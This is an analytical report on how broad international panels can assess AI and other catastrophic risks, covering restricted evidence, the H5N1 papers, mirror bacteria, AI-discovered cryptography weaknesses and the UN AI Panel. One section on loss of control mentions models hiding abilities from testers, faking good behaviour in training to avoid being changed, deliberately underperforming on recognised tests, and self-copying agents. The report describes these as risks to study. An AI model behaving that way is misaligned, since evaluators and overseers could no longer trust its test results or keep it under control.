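Patterns of misuse also differ between countries. The panel's example is fraud in East Africa, where an AI-powered scam might involve mobile money and messages in local languages. A tester in London who had never used mobile money would be unlikely to think of it. The effects of ordinary use are also hard to generalise. One study found a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect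 on jobs or wages. If two rich countries can differ that much, a panel shouldn't assume that either result applies to Indonesia. Yet most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking places.

### Countries that look like bystanders

These contributions mostly concern harms from using AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), of the Kenya-based ILINA Program, explicitly set those harms aside. They make the more ambitious argument that governments in the Global South could affect whether highly capable, misaligned AI causes a global catastrophe. They think most work on governing AI for catastrophic risk has overlooked these countries because it concentrates on the United States, China and Europe.

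They make four claims. First, some of these countries could host the training of dangerous models, on their own supercomputers or in data centres that foreign companies rent, so their domestic rules would matter. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and four were among the world's 500 fastest. Second, companies have relied on workers in these countries to help train models by rating the models' answers. Third, developers anywhere can modify a powerful model once its weights are public. Fourth, these countries and their coalitions have often shaped international rules.

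Three years later, the claim about released models has held up best. Anyone with modest resources can retrain one, which can weaken its safeguards, so every country's laws matter a little. The claim about supercomputers looks weaker, because all countries outside the United States and China together had only a tenth of the computing power in 2025. Large data centres planned in the United Arab Emirates may change that, but only for one very rich country. Control over human ratings never gave countries much influence, because companies can move the work elsewhere, and they now do more of their training on tasks that a computer can mark.

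The diplomatic claim relies on past negotiations. In talks over drug patents, developing countries argued that public health should come before intellectual property, and the World Trade Organization's members accepted much of this in 2001. In climate talks, many of the same countries have argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues worry that if these countries decided highly capable AI was essential to their development, a large bloc might resist safety rules that the leading AI countries had agreed on.

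So far this influence is mostly potential. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Countries absent from the discussions can't block much, though they can decline to apply the results.

The paper better supports including these countries for the sake of legitimacy than for their knowledge. If a safety agreement needs India's cooperation, it helps if Indian scientists took part in the assessment it is based on. But a country's ability to obstruct an agreement doesn't make its experts better judges of how dangerous the models are.

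### Who can judge loss of control?

Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals people don't want and people can't stop them. The obvious objection is that someone who has spent ten years studying mobile-money fraud in Kenya may know nothing about whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers. Putting that person on a chapter about loss of control because the panel needed an African author would be a mistake, and a critic could fairly use it against the whole report.

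Testing frontier models takes specialised skills. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how these tests can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well during training just to avoid being changed. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise a test and temporarily do worse on it, and that some methods for catching this need access to a model's internal workings. Knowing a country well doesn't help an evaluator spot these problems or get that access.

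But this objection rules people out for lacking relevant skills, whichever country they are from. A computer scientist in Bengaluru who studies how models deceive their testers qualifies, while one in Boston who studies image compression probably doesn't. Bengaluru may have fewer qualified people, so an organiser who wants several will have to search harder and may have to pay for training.

The objection also overstates what specialists know. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape control, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Specialists are much better than other people at interpreting test results, but their estimates of the overall danger deserve less deference because these also depend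 on how companies, governments and the public would respond to the first signs of trouble.

Some of that is deployment knowledge after all. An AI agent that was copying itself or moving money would do it through particular banks, phone networks and data centres, and whether anyone noticed would depend on who was watching them. The expert on mobile-money fraud may know how long a suspicious pattern of transfers can go unreported in Kenya. The chapter's author could ask for that estimate without giving the expert a vote on whether the model was deceptive.

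A panel could choose authors for the chapter by testing how well candidates analyse public evidence. Anthropic's analysis of the British test, for example, includes a close study of the main transcript. An organiser could ask candidates to explain what the model did, what else might explain it, and which further test would distinguish between these explanations. People in Nairobi and San Francisco could work from the same material, and the organiser could mark their answers without knowing where they came from.

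## How can a broad panel assess dangers whose details are restricted?

Anthropic cut METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, but some information is dangerous even when nobody's profits depend on it. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom's examples of hazardous information range from precise data to vague ideas. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is hazardous because someone might use it directly. The idea that a certain kind of weapon is possible can be hazardous too, since people who learn of it know what to pursue. Drawing attention to a public but obscure fact can also be dangerous.

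### Where open review goes wrong

The IPCC relies on published literature and open review, which help people find mistakes. But if a panel on pathogen risks worked the same way, a reviewer who explained why a method for making a pathogen wouldn't work would be helping to improve the method, and the comment would be published online with the authors' reply.

A panel that uses only published sources can still reveal dangerous information, because an assessment gathers scattered results and puts them in order. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The US government got a court order blocking publication, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

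The number of people involved matters too. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent for five people and 33 per cent for a panel of 40. With as many people as the IPCC's 664 seventh-assessment authors, a leak would be almost certain. This is a reason to keep the group small, but nationality is not part of the formula. Five people from five continents are no more likely to leak than five from one city, unless some of their governments put pressure on them.

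Assessors of AI have mostly avoided the problem by leaving out restricted evidence. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted that the first version of the International AI Safety Report relied on published sources and had no mechanism for classified or proprietary data.

A panel can do a lot of useful work without restricted details. To study how countries would cope with an engineered pandemic, it can assume a virus that spreads as easily as measles without asking how anyone would make one. The restricted details matter mostly for judging how hard an attack would be and how soon someone could carry it out.

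### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams, so the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do.

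In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings and sharing the details needed to repeat the experiments only privately, with researchers and health officials who needed them. But nobody could set up a system for this quickly. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, and laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a strong claim because they would be checking wild viruses for the changes found in the experiments. Unpublished details could also fall under export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods.

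The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a meeting of 22 people in Geneva in February 2012, including the two lead researchers, journal editors, funders, heads of influenza laboratories and people from the countries that had supplied the original viruses. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, and Kawaoka's had used a gene from a Vietnamese one. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety.

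The American board met again in late March, with revised papers and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who had opposed full publication, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it granted, before sending the final version to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

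An American board gave the first advice on Dutch research with an Indonesian virus, and the Dutch government had its own veto. The Geneva meeting included more countries and reached a different answer, but this doesn't show that the added countries caused the difference. Many of the participants worked on influenza and wanted such research to continue, and few were security specialists. The group represented more countries than the American board but probably a narrower range of views. The American board also changed its mind, without any foreign members.

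Nobody seems to have misused the papers since, but that is only weak evidence that publishing them was wise. The more useful lesson is that a panel has more options if it reviews risky experiments before they begin. Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, so the board could only protect the details. The US government moved toward earlier review in March 2012, when it told its agencies to review certain kinds of research on dangerous pathogens for possible misuse.

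### What Indonesia could withhold

Indonesia had already fought over who benefits from its viruses. In early 2007, when it had more H5N1 deaths than any other country, it stopped sending samples to the WHO's network of influenza laboratories. Officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without consulting them, and Indonesians would probably have been among the last people able to buy it. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that countries have rights over viruses from their territory.

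The refusal was risky for Indonesians and everyone else, because the network could no longer track how the virus was changing where it killed the most people. But it worked as a bargaining move. In May 2011, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in which countries agreed to share samples quickly. In return, vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts promising, for example, to donate or reserve part of their pandemic vaccine. Companies that use the network also help pay for it.

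That deal covers only influenza. WHO members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the rules on sharing samples and benefits to an annex. Governments can't sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex. The main text sets a target for participating manufacturers to give the WHO access, during a pandemic, to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, and to donate at least half of that share.

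The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans from July, one from the African group and one from the European Union. Both would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing databases of genetic sequences and binding contracts. They disagree about where to keep samples and data, who may pass them on and when a company starts to owe something in return. A September round ended without consensus, and delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). WHO's November update, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), gave May 2027 as the target.

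The annex is meant to make the sharing of dangerous pathogens and their sequences "rapid" and "transparent". Health officials need this to design tests and vaccines, but some biosecurity specialists want to limit access to a few kinds of sequence data. The choice of databases, and whether users must identify themselves, will therefore affect security as well as fairness.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026), of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that samples give poorer countries much power. Love points out that companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere, and that making access to information conditional slows down scientists trying to develop a vaccine. Governments could instead demand a share of the products when manufacturers apply to sell them. This argument is convincing for a virus that has already reached 50 countries, but less so for the first weeks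 of an outbreak, when one country may have all the samples and other countries most need them.

A panel on catastrophic risk might similarly need a government's records of a laboratory accident, an unusual outbreak or an AI-enabled attack on a bank. A government with no say in the assessment has less reason to share them. Including countries that have few specialists in the subject could therefore give the panel more information, even if their experts are not better judges.

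### A warning about mirror life

Most of life's building blocks can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. In December 2024, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* against building whole bacteria from such mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Adamala and her co-authors thought that building one was at least a decade away and would require a lot of money.

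The group began with a few researchers, some of whom, including Adamala, had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They added specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity, many of whom were sceptical at first. By the time they published, they also had a technical report of about 300 pages. They went public because scientists could easily have kept taking harmless-looking steps towards mirror bacteria without knowing where those steps led.

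No government nominated the 38 authors, so they could work quickly and in private. They worked in nine countries, but most were in the United States or Britain. Six (16 per cent) worked in the Global South, three of them in China and one each in Brazil, India and Singapore. None worked in Africa. Mirror bacteria could spread through soils and farms everywhere, so a specialist in African crops or tropical soils would have been useful.

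The group then asked for a wider debate and helped organise international meetings, starting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 2025. Having a small group check a danger privately and then invite everyone else to challenge the published argument works well when the danger is many years away. It wouldn't have worked for H5N1, where the dangerous viruses already existed.

### A weakness in the internet's cryptography

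Security researchers have traditionally told a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. In 2026, two AI companies had to adapt this practice to a flaw that no single company can repair, in the mathematics that protects much of the internet.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to make public and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

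By then, the subject had been secret for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI standards centre about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it isn't clear that they all did.

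The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 3 December, the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the centre had learned of it through classified channels, and told journalists to ask the NSA who had made it. The public first heard of it on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to the newer standards. Eight technology companies backed that call the same day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

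The order was therefore the discoverers, the US government, at least one close ally and some companies, and then everybody else. This order is reasonable because the NSA has the mathematicians to check the work, and publishing the method would help attackers before most organisations could change their systems. But it leaves most governments with a hard decision. A central bank in Accra, for example, must either replace its encryption in a hurry, which is expensive and could take payments offline, or wait until it knows more. It received the same public advice as everyone else, but it can't judge how urgent the change is.

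*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts who lacked the details tried to work out from the NSA's guidance which algorithms were weak, or passed on what they had heard from unnamed sources. Those who knew the details had reportedly promised to keep them secret. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

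The companies can disclose more about an attack when nobody yet depends on the mathematics it targets. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail, because neither affected any system in use. Cryptographers could check both, but one was easier to check than the other. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that when an attack runs in a few hours, the discoverer can share the code so that anyone can see it work. An attack that only speeds up an enormous calculation is harder to confirm, and even with a computer-checked proof, an expert must make sure that it proves the right thing.

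A panel could test a secret attack without learning how it works. It could create new secret keys for a weaker version of the algorithm and ask the company to recover them. Success would show that the attack was real. The panel would still learn which algorithm was weak, so its members would have to keep that secret. They would also need to judge how much harder the attack would be against the full-strength algorithm. But the test wouldn't require a security agency, and cryptographers in Brazil or India could run it as well as those in the United States.

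### Who could use the strongest hacking models

AI companies have also restricted access to models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes extending access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met the company's security requirements.

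Anthropic didn't list the countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), citing the Financial Times, named 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Of the 14 countries, only India and South Korea would be classed as Global South in counts of authors, and South Korea is rich. None is in Africa or Latin America. The programme may reach further than the list suggests, because most of the new partners also provide critical infrastructure to other countries.

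Access also proved easy to lose. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The company withdrew them worldwide, as iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported. Two weeks later, the government restored access for some "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 of them according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). It has since lifted the controls, and Anthropic offers the latest version to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In September, OpenAI similarly limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

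iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported the view that the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) objected to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI and called for a new oversight model to end them. Its complaint about who decides is fair, since no African government had any say, but it doesn't show that wider release would be safe. A model that finds holes in a Kenyan hospital's software would help the hospital, but it would also help a criminal gang attacking it.

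Under the June order, an international panel's members outside the United States would have lost access to Mythos 5 overnight, even halfway through testing. Two weeks later, a decision in Washington would have restored access to Americans first. A panel that needs to test restricted models should get written agreements from both the company and the government that can switch the models off.

### Scientific advice under the weapons treaties

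Governments have more experience jointly assessing secret dangers from chemical weapons than from AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with 193 member states, has a 25-person Scientific Advisory Board. Governments nominate candidates, and the organisation's director-general chooses among them, taking regional balance into account. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The board can also set up temporary groups with outside experts, and one has been studying AI.

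Regional balance didn't help the board when no government would share what it knew. In a report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the board mentioned a former Soviet scientist's account of a new family of nerve agents called Novichok, but wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. According to German press reports in 2018, Germany's intelligence service had obtained a sample in the 1990s and shared its findings with several Western allies. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England.

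The OPCW handled the aftermath better. At Britain's request, OPCW experts collected samples and sent them to independent laboratories that the organisation had already approved. The public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the poison without naming the chemical. The full report, with the name and structure, went to every member government, though not every government had a chemist who could judge it. In November 2019, the members agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

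The treaty that bans biological weapons has no comparable board. Its members have discussed one for years, and in 2022 they set up a working group whose tasks included recommending a way to review science and technology. One dispute is about membership. A small committee could work faster than a large body open to experts from every state, but it would leave most countries out. Several proposals combined the two, with an open group for discussion and a small, regionally balanced committee to write the reports. The working group came close to agreeing on a package in December 2024 but couldn't reach consensus.

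The UN AI Panel can't fill this gap, because the General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters, which excludes chemical and biological risks in the military domain. That line is hard to draw. In its preliminary report, the panel warns that AI may help inexperienced private actors misuse biotechnology, but the same knowledge could help a terrorist or an army, and security agencies hold much of the evidence about both. The exclusion probably made it easier for governments to agree on a panel, but it also leaves no regionally balanced scientific body to assess how far AI helps states make biological weapons.

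### Four ways to handle restricted evidence

These cases suggest four arrangements for a broad panel.

| Arrangement | Who is excluded | Who can check the findings | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | No person, but some of the most important evidence | Anyone | The panel misses a danger that insiders know about |
| Vetted subgroup | Members who can't get clearance, often because of nationality | The subgroup | Someone leaks, or clearance removes the people most likely to disagree |
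| Trusted intermediary | Everyone outside the intermediary | Its staff, and other bodies with the same access | It loses access, or becomes too close to its sources |
| Conclusions without methods | Everyone except the discoverers and those they brief | The discoverers and a few governments | A false alarm goes uncorrected, or people ignore a true one |

Using only public evidence is the best default, because it treats all members alike and is enough for most of the subject. The Novichok case shows the weakness of this approach, but the board at least stated that it lacked information. A panel on AI should do the same, so that readers don't mistake a lack of public evidence for evidence of safety.

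Showing the restricted details only to a vetted subgroup would change who makes the judgement. The UN AI Panel has members from China, Russia and Iran, and the NSA is unlikely to brief them on a weakness in American encryption. The members who got clearance would mostly come from the United States and its allies. They would have read similar intelligence and would tend to make similar mistakes, which would undo much of the benefit of a varied panel. The other members would have to endorse findings without seeing the evidence behind them.

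Letting a few specialists from different regions read restricted details works better when the secret belongs to no single country. For a hazardous biology paper, each of the five regional groups could name one trusted specialist, and the five could read it in a secure room. The formula for leaks gives no reason to choose them all from the country that did the research. If export controls applied, they would still need a government's permission, as Fouchier found.

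The Salisbury investigation is the best model for a trusted intermediary, but it relied on conditions that AI lacks. A treaty already existed, its members had agreed in advance how to approve laboratories and protect secrets, and the OPCW belonged to all of them. The closest equivalents in AI are evaluators that a company chooses to let in, such as METR, and national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A government that distrusts Britain has little reason to trust its institute. A broad panel could reduce this problem by writing the questions itself and sending them to two intermediaries in different countries. If both answered that a model gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the panel could report that without seeing the test. Disagreement between them would also be informative, though the panel might not be able to find out the reason for it.

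Disclosing conclusions without methods is the weakest arrangement for a scientific panel, but sometimes no other is available. Governments have good reason to be suspicious of it. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim was false. It relied heavily on an informant whom American officials had never questioned directly, and other council members couldn't check it.

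The cryptography warning has better support, because two rival companies made discoveries separately and a second government, Britain's, called the finding valid. But the companies haven't disclosed whether they found the same weakness, and Britain heard about it from the United States. A panel could report such a warning if it named who had checked it and said whether the checks were independent.

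The panel could also ask the companies to set a date for publishing their methods. Secrecy about cryptography loses most of its purpose once organisations have replaced the weak algorithms, though recordings of old encrypted messages will still be vulnerable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new algorithms in the first half of 2027, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. If the companies published their methods after these moves, cryptographers everywhere could check whether the warnings of December 2026 were accurate. A panel would then have some evidence about how far to trust the same companies and agencies next time. The same promise wouldn't work in biology, because a recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

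## What happened when AI assessment tried to be both broad and fast?

Most evidence about AI isn't secret, but it goes out of date quickly. The United Nations panel's July report cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If an assessment was accurate on the day it came out, then t months later it would understate the length of those tasks by a factor of

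2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. After one year the factor is between 3 and 8. After five years, which is a short cycle for the IPCC, it would be between about 380 and 33,000. The trend may not last that long, and task length is only one measure of ability. But an AI assessment written on the IPCC's schedule would mostly describe systems that people had stopped using.

Wider participation tends to slow an assessment down. A ministry with two climate staff needs longer to review a draft than one with 50, and a researcher with little funding needs longer to publish the study that the draft should cite.

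### Each IPCC cycle has taken longer

The IPCC's cycles have grown longer, according to dates collected by Carbon Brief. The table gives the length of each cycle from its opening session to its synthesis report.

| Assessment | Start to synthesis report | Time to agree a timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First (from 1988) | 1 year 9 months | 7 months |
| Second (from 1992) | 3 years 10 months | 1 year 4 months |
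| Third (from 1997) | 4 years | 1 year 1 month |
| Fourth (from 2002) | 5 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Fifth (from 2008) | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Sixth (from 2015) | 7 years 5 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Seventh (from 2023) | Planned for 2029 | Over 3 years 4 months so far |

A small, mostly Western group wrote the first IPCC assessment in less than two years, while the sixth had authors of 90 nationalities and took more than seven. Inclusion can't be the only reason the sixth took longer, because the literature also grew enormously between the two, and IPCC documents attribute the sixth cycle's length to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports. It is unclear how much of the extra time went into including more people.

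### Almost three years of argument about ten months

Governments disagree over whether to finish the seventh assessment in time for the next global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, which ends in November 2028. Some want all three working group reports finished before then. Others want the reports on impacts and on mitigation to come later.

The governments that want more time say it would help inclusion. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that at the October session in Addis Ababa, India's delegates spoke of "profound concerns" about whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and pointed to governments' limited capacity. In small governments, the same experts may have to both write and review. A longer timetable would also allow a later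 cut-off date for literature, which would help Southern researchers who find it harder to get into journals. *Between urgency and inclusion* (Mohite, 2025) quotes a campaigner at Climate Action Network who fears that a short timetable would again favour rich countries, which have more technical staff and publish more of the research.

Supporters of the 2028 date reply that the schedule isn't unusually short. Climate Analytics (2025) estimated that it would make the whole cycle about six and a half years long, similar to the previous two. Bomzan gets less than three years by counting from August 2025, when the IPCC selected its authors. Both figures can be right, but the shorter one better reflects how rushed the authors will be. The IPCC's co-chairs also defended the overlapping reviews, which they had planned so that experts could see two drafts at once.

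The makeup of the two camps weakens the case for delay. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted the 2028 date, while the least developed countries, the small island states and many developed countries wanted it. A government like Vanuatu's has far fewer people to review a draft than China's. The small states may also find the reviews a strain but accept it to have the science before the stocktake. After the Addis Ababa session, a climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the continued delay by "a handful of countries" was a "travesty". Youba Sokona, a former IPCC vice-chair and a prominent voice for developing countries, has also called for a faster timetable.

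Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some comments about inclusivity were legitimate. This seems right, since an official in Nairobi who is short of staff and a government that dislikes the likely findings on fossil fuels can make the same complaint. In Lima in 2025, the co-chairs tried to address that complaint by offering longer review periods and moving the last approval session to September 2028. Governments still didn't agree, so review time was probably not the only obstacle.

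In Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven possible timelines to four. The last working group report would come out in September 2028 under the earliest option and July 2029 under the latest, a difference of ten months that governments have argued about for almost three years. In December they postponed the decision again, until March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publishing everything in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. The countries that want a later date may therefore get it even if the others never agree. Carbon Brief reports that Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, said the work could continue but "under very difficult conditions".

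### A plan for two reports

In July 2024, the American think tank Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI governance researchers held a workshop on how to avoid this problem in AI. In the resulting paper, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to governments.

They thought that even the choice of subject would be contentious. A report only on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate the many countries that worry more about missing its benefits. If the report also covered the benefits, it would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it had diluted the focus on risks.

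Evidence was another difficulty, because peer review is slow and a report that relied on it would miss much of the newest work. Companies also keep some of that work private. Who controlled the text mattered too. Independent scientists can write quickly and discuss uncertain futures. Governments are more likely to act on findings they helped draft, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken it.

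Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would jointly report on AI's benefits and risks every few years. A separate body would publish a report on advanced AI at least once a year, and independent academics would control the text. The two would share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

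Each of the three possible hosts for the yearly report had a drawback. The network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few members. The OECD had long experience with yearly reports but a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more inclusive but had less secure funding.

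The paper advised against having scientists write a purely technical report under the UN. Such a report might dilute the content on AI risks and would lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN's committee on radiation works in a somewhat similar way, with governments supplying data and commenting on drafts but not approving the reports. But radiation science changes slowly, and the committee has only 31 member countries and stays away from economics. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if there could be only one report, a scientific one led by the UN was probably the most viable.

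### A broad review, but a narrow group of writers

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which was close to the proposed yearly report, had already come out in May 2024. Ireland's adviser recorded a dissent about its "excessively negative" tone. Pouget and colleagues noted that only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, had taken part, and that Britain alone had set the rules.

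The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February, 13 months after the first. More than 100 experts contributed. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, but it gave "technical feedback only". Senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations also commented, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Qhala in Kenya. The writers had full discretion over the text and took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for the text.

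The advisers came from many more places than the writers. The table leaves out the three international organisations that nominated advisers and three writers whose workplaces are unclear. It doesn't count Israel or Türkiye as part of the Global South.

| Group | Total | In the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Countries listed as nominating advisers | 29 | 14 (48%) |
| Senior advisers, by workplace | 24 | 4 (17%) |
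| Writers below the chair, by workplace | 30 | 1 (3%) |

Of the 30 writers, 11 work at institutions in the United States and 11 in Britain. Canada, France and Germany have two each, and the Netherlands has one. The only writer at an institution in the Global South is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Some of the others may have grown up in the Global South, but none works in Africa, Latin America or India.

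This arrangement saves time because reviewers in 29 countries can read a draft at the same time, and 30 writers who mostly know the same literature can agree on a text quickly. But reviewers mostly respond to what is already in the draft. An adviser from Kenya can correct a sentence about Kenya, but will find it harder to get a new chapter added once the writers have settled the outline.

The 2026 edition also saved time by covering less. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN AI Panel's work. The United States is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers, although more than a third of the writers work there.

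### Forty people and 17 weeks

The UN chose scientists rather than governments to write its own report. The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in August 2025 and asked it for a yearly report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, all outside the military domain. An open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, selected for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions, and men and women. The rules allowed at most two people of any nationality. About one in 65 applicants got a seat, compared with one in four nominees for the IPCC's sixth assessment.

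The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 governments didn't vote. The panel can't make rules or recommend policies, but the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The United States has the most frontier AI of any country, and its government had rejected the panel before the members met.

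The members first met on 3 March and elected as co-chairs Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, 17 weeks later. The IPCC's two review rounds alone normally take at least 16 weeks. The UN AI Panel may consult outside experts informally, but it seems to have no comparable open review, and its findings don't need the UN's approval.

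The American vote against the members therefore didn't delay the report. Under the IPCC's rules, a government that opposed the whole project could have objected to the timetable, the budget and then each sentence of the summary.

### Where the 40 members work

The panel looks very broad by nationality. Of its 40 members, 21, or 53 per cent, come from the Global South, again leaving out Israel and Türkiye. But several have built their careers elsewhere, according to the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* list. The Senegalese member works at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zürich, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada.

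| Global South share | By nationality | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC's seventh assessment | 50% | 42% |
| UN AI Panel | 53% | 30–38% |

The UN AI Panel's figure is a range because three members are hard to assign to one country. Ressa co-founded a news site in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York, while the other two work for organisations that operate in several countries. Even at the top of the range, the gap between the two counts is 15 percentage points, compared with eight for the IPCC. Each member accounts for two and a half points, so a few appointments could change the result.

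The difference is largest for Africa. Eight members are citizens of African countries, but only three clearly work on the continent, in South Africa, Uganda and Kenya. The one in Kenya leads a Microsoft laboratory. Counted by workplace, Africa's share of the panel is probably no bigger than its share of the IPCC's authors.

Counting people by where they work can understate their ties to their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg but also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. As with the IPCC, whether the count by workplace or by home country matters more depends on the reason for inclusion.

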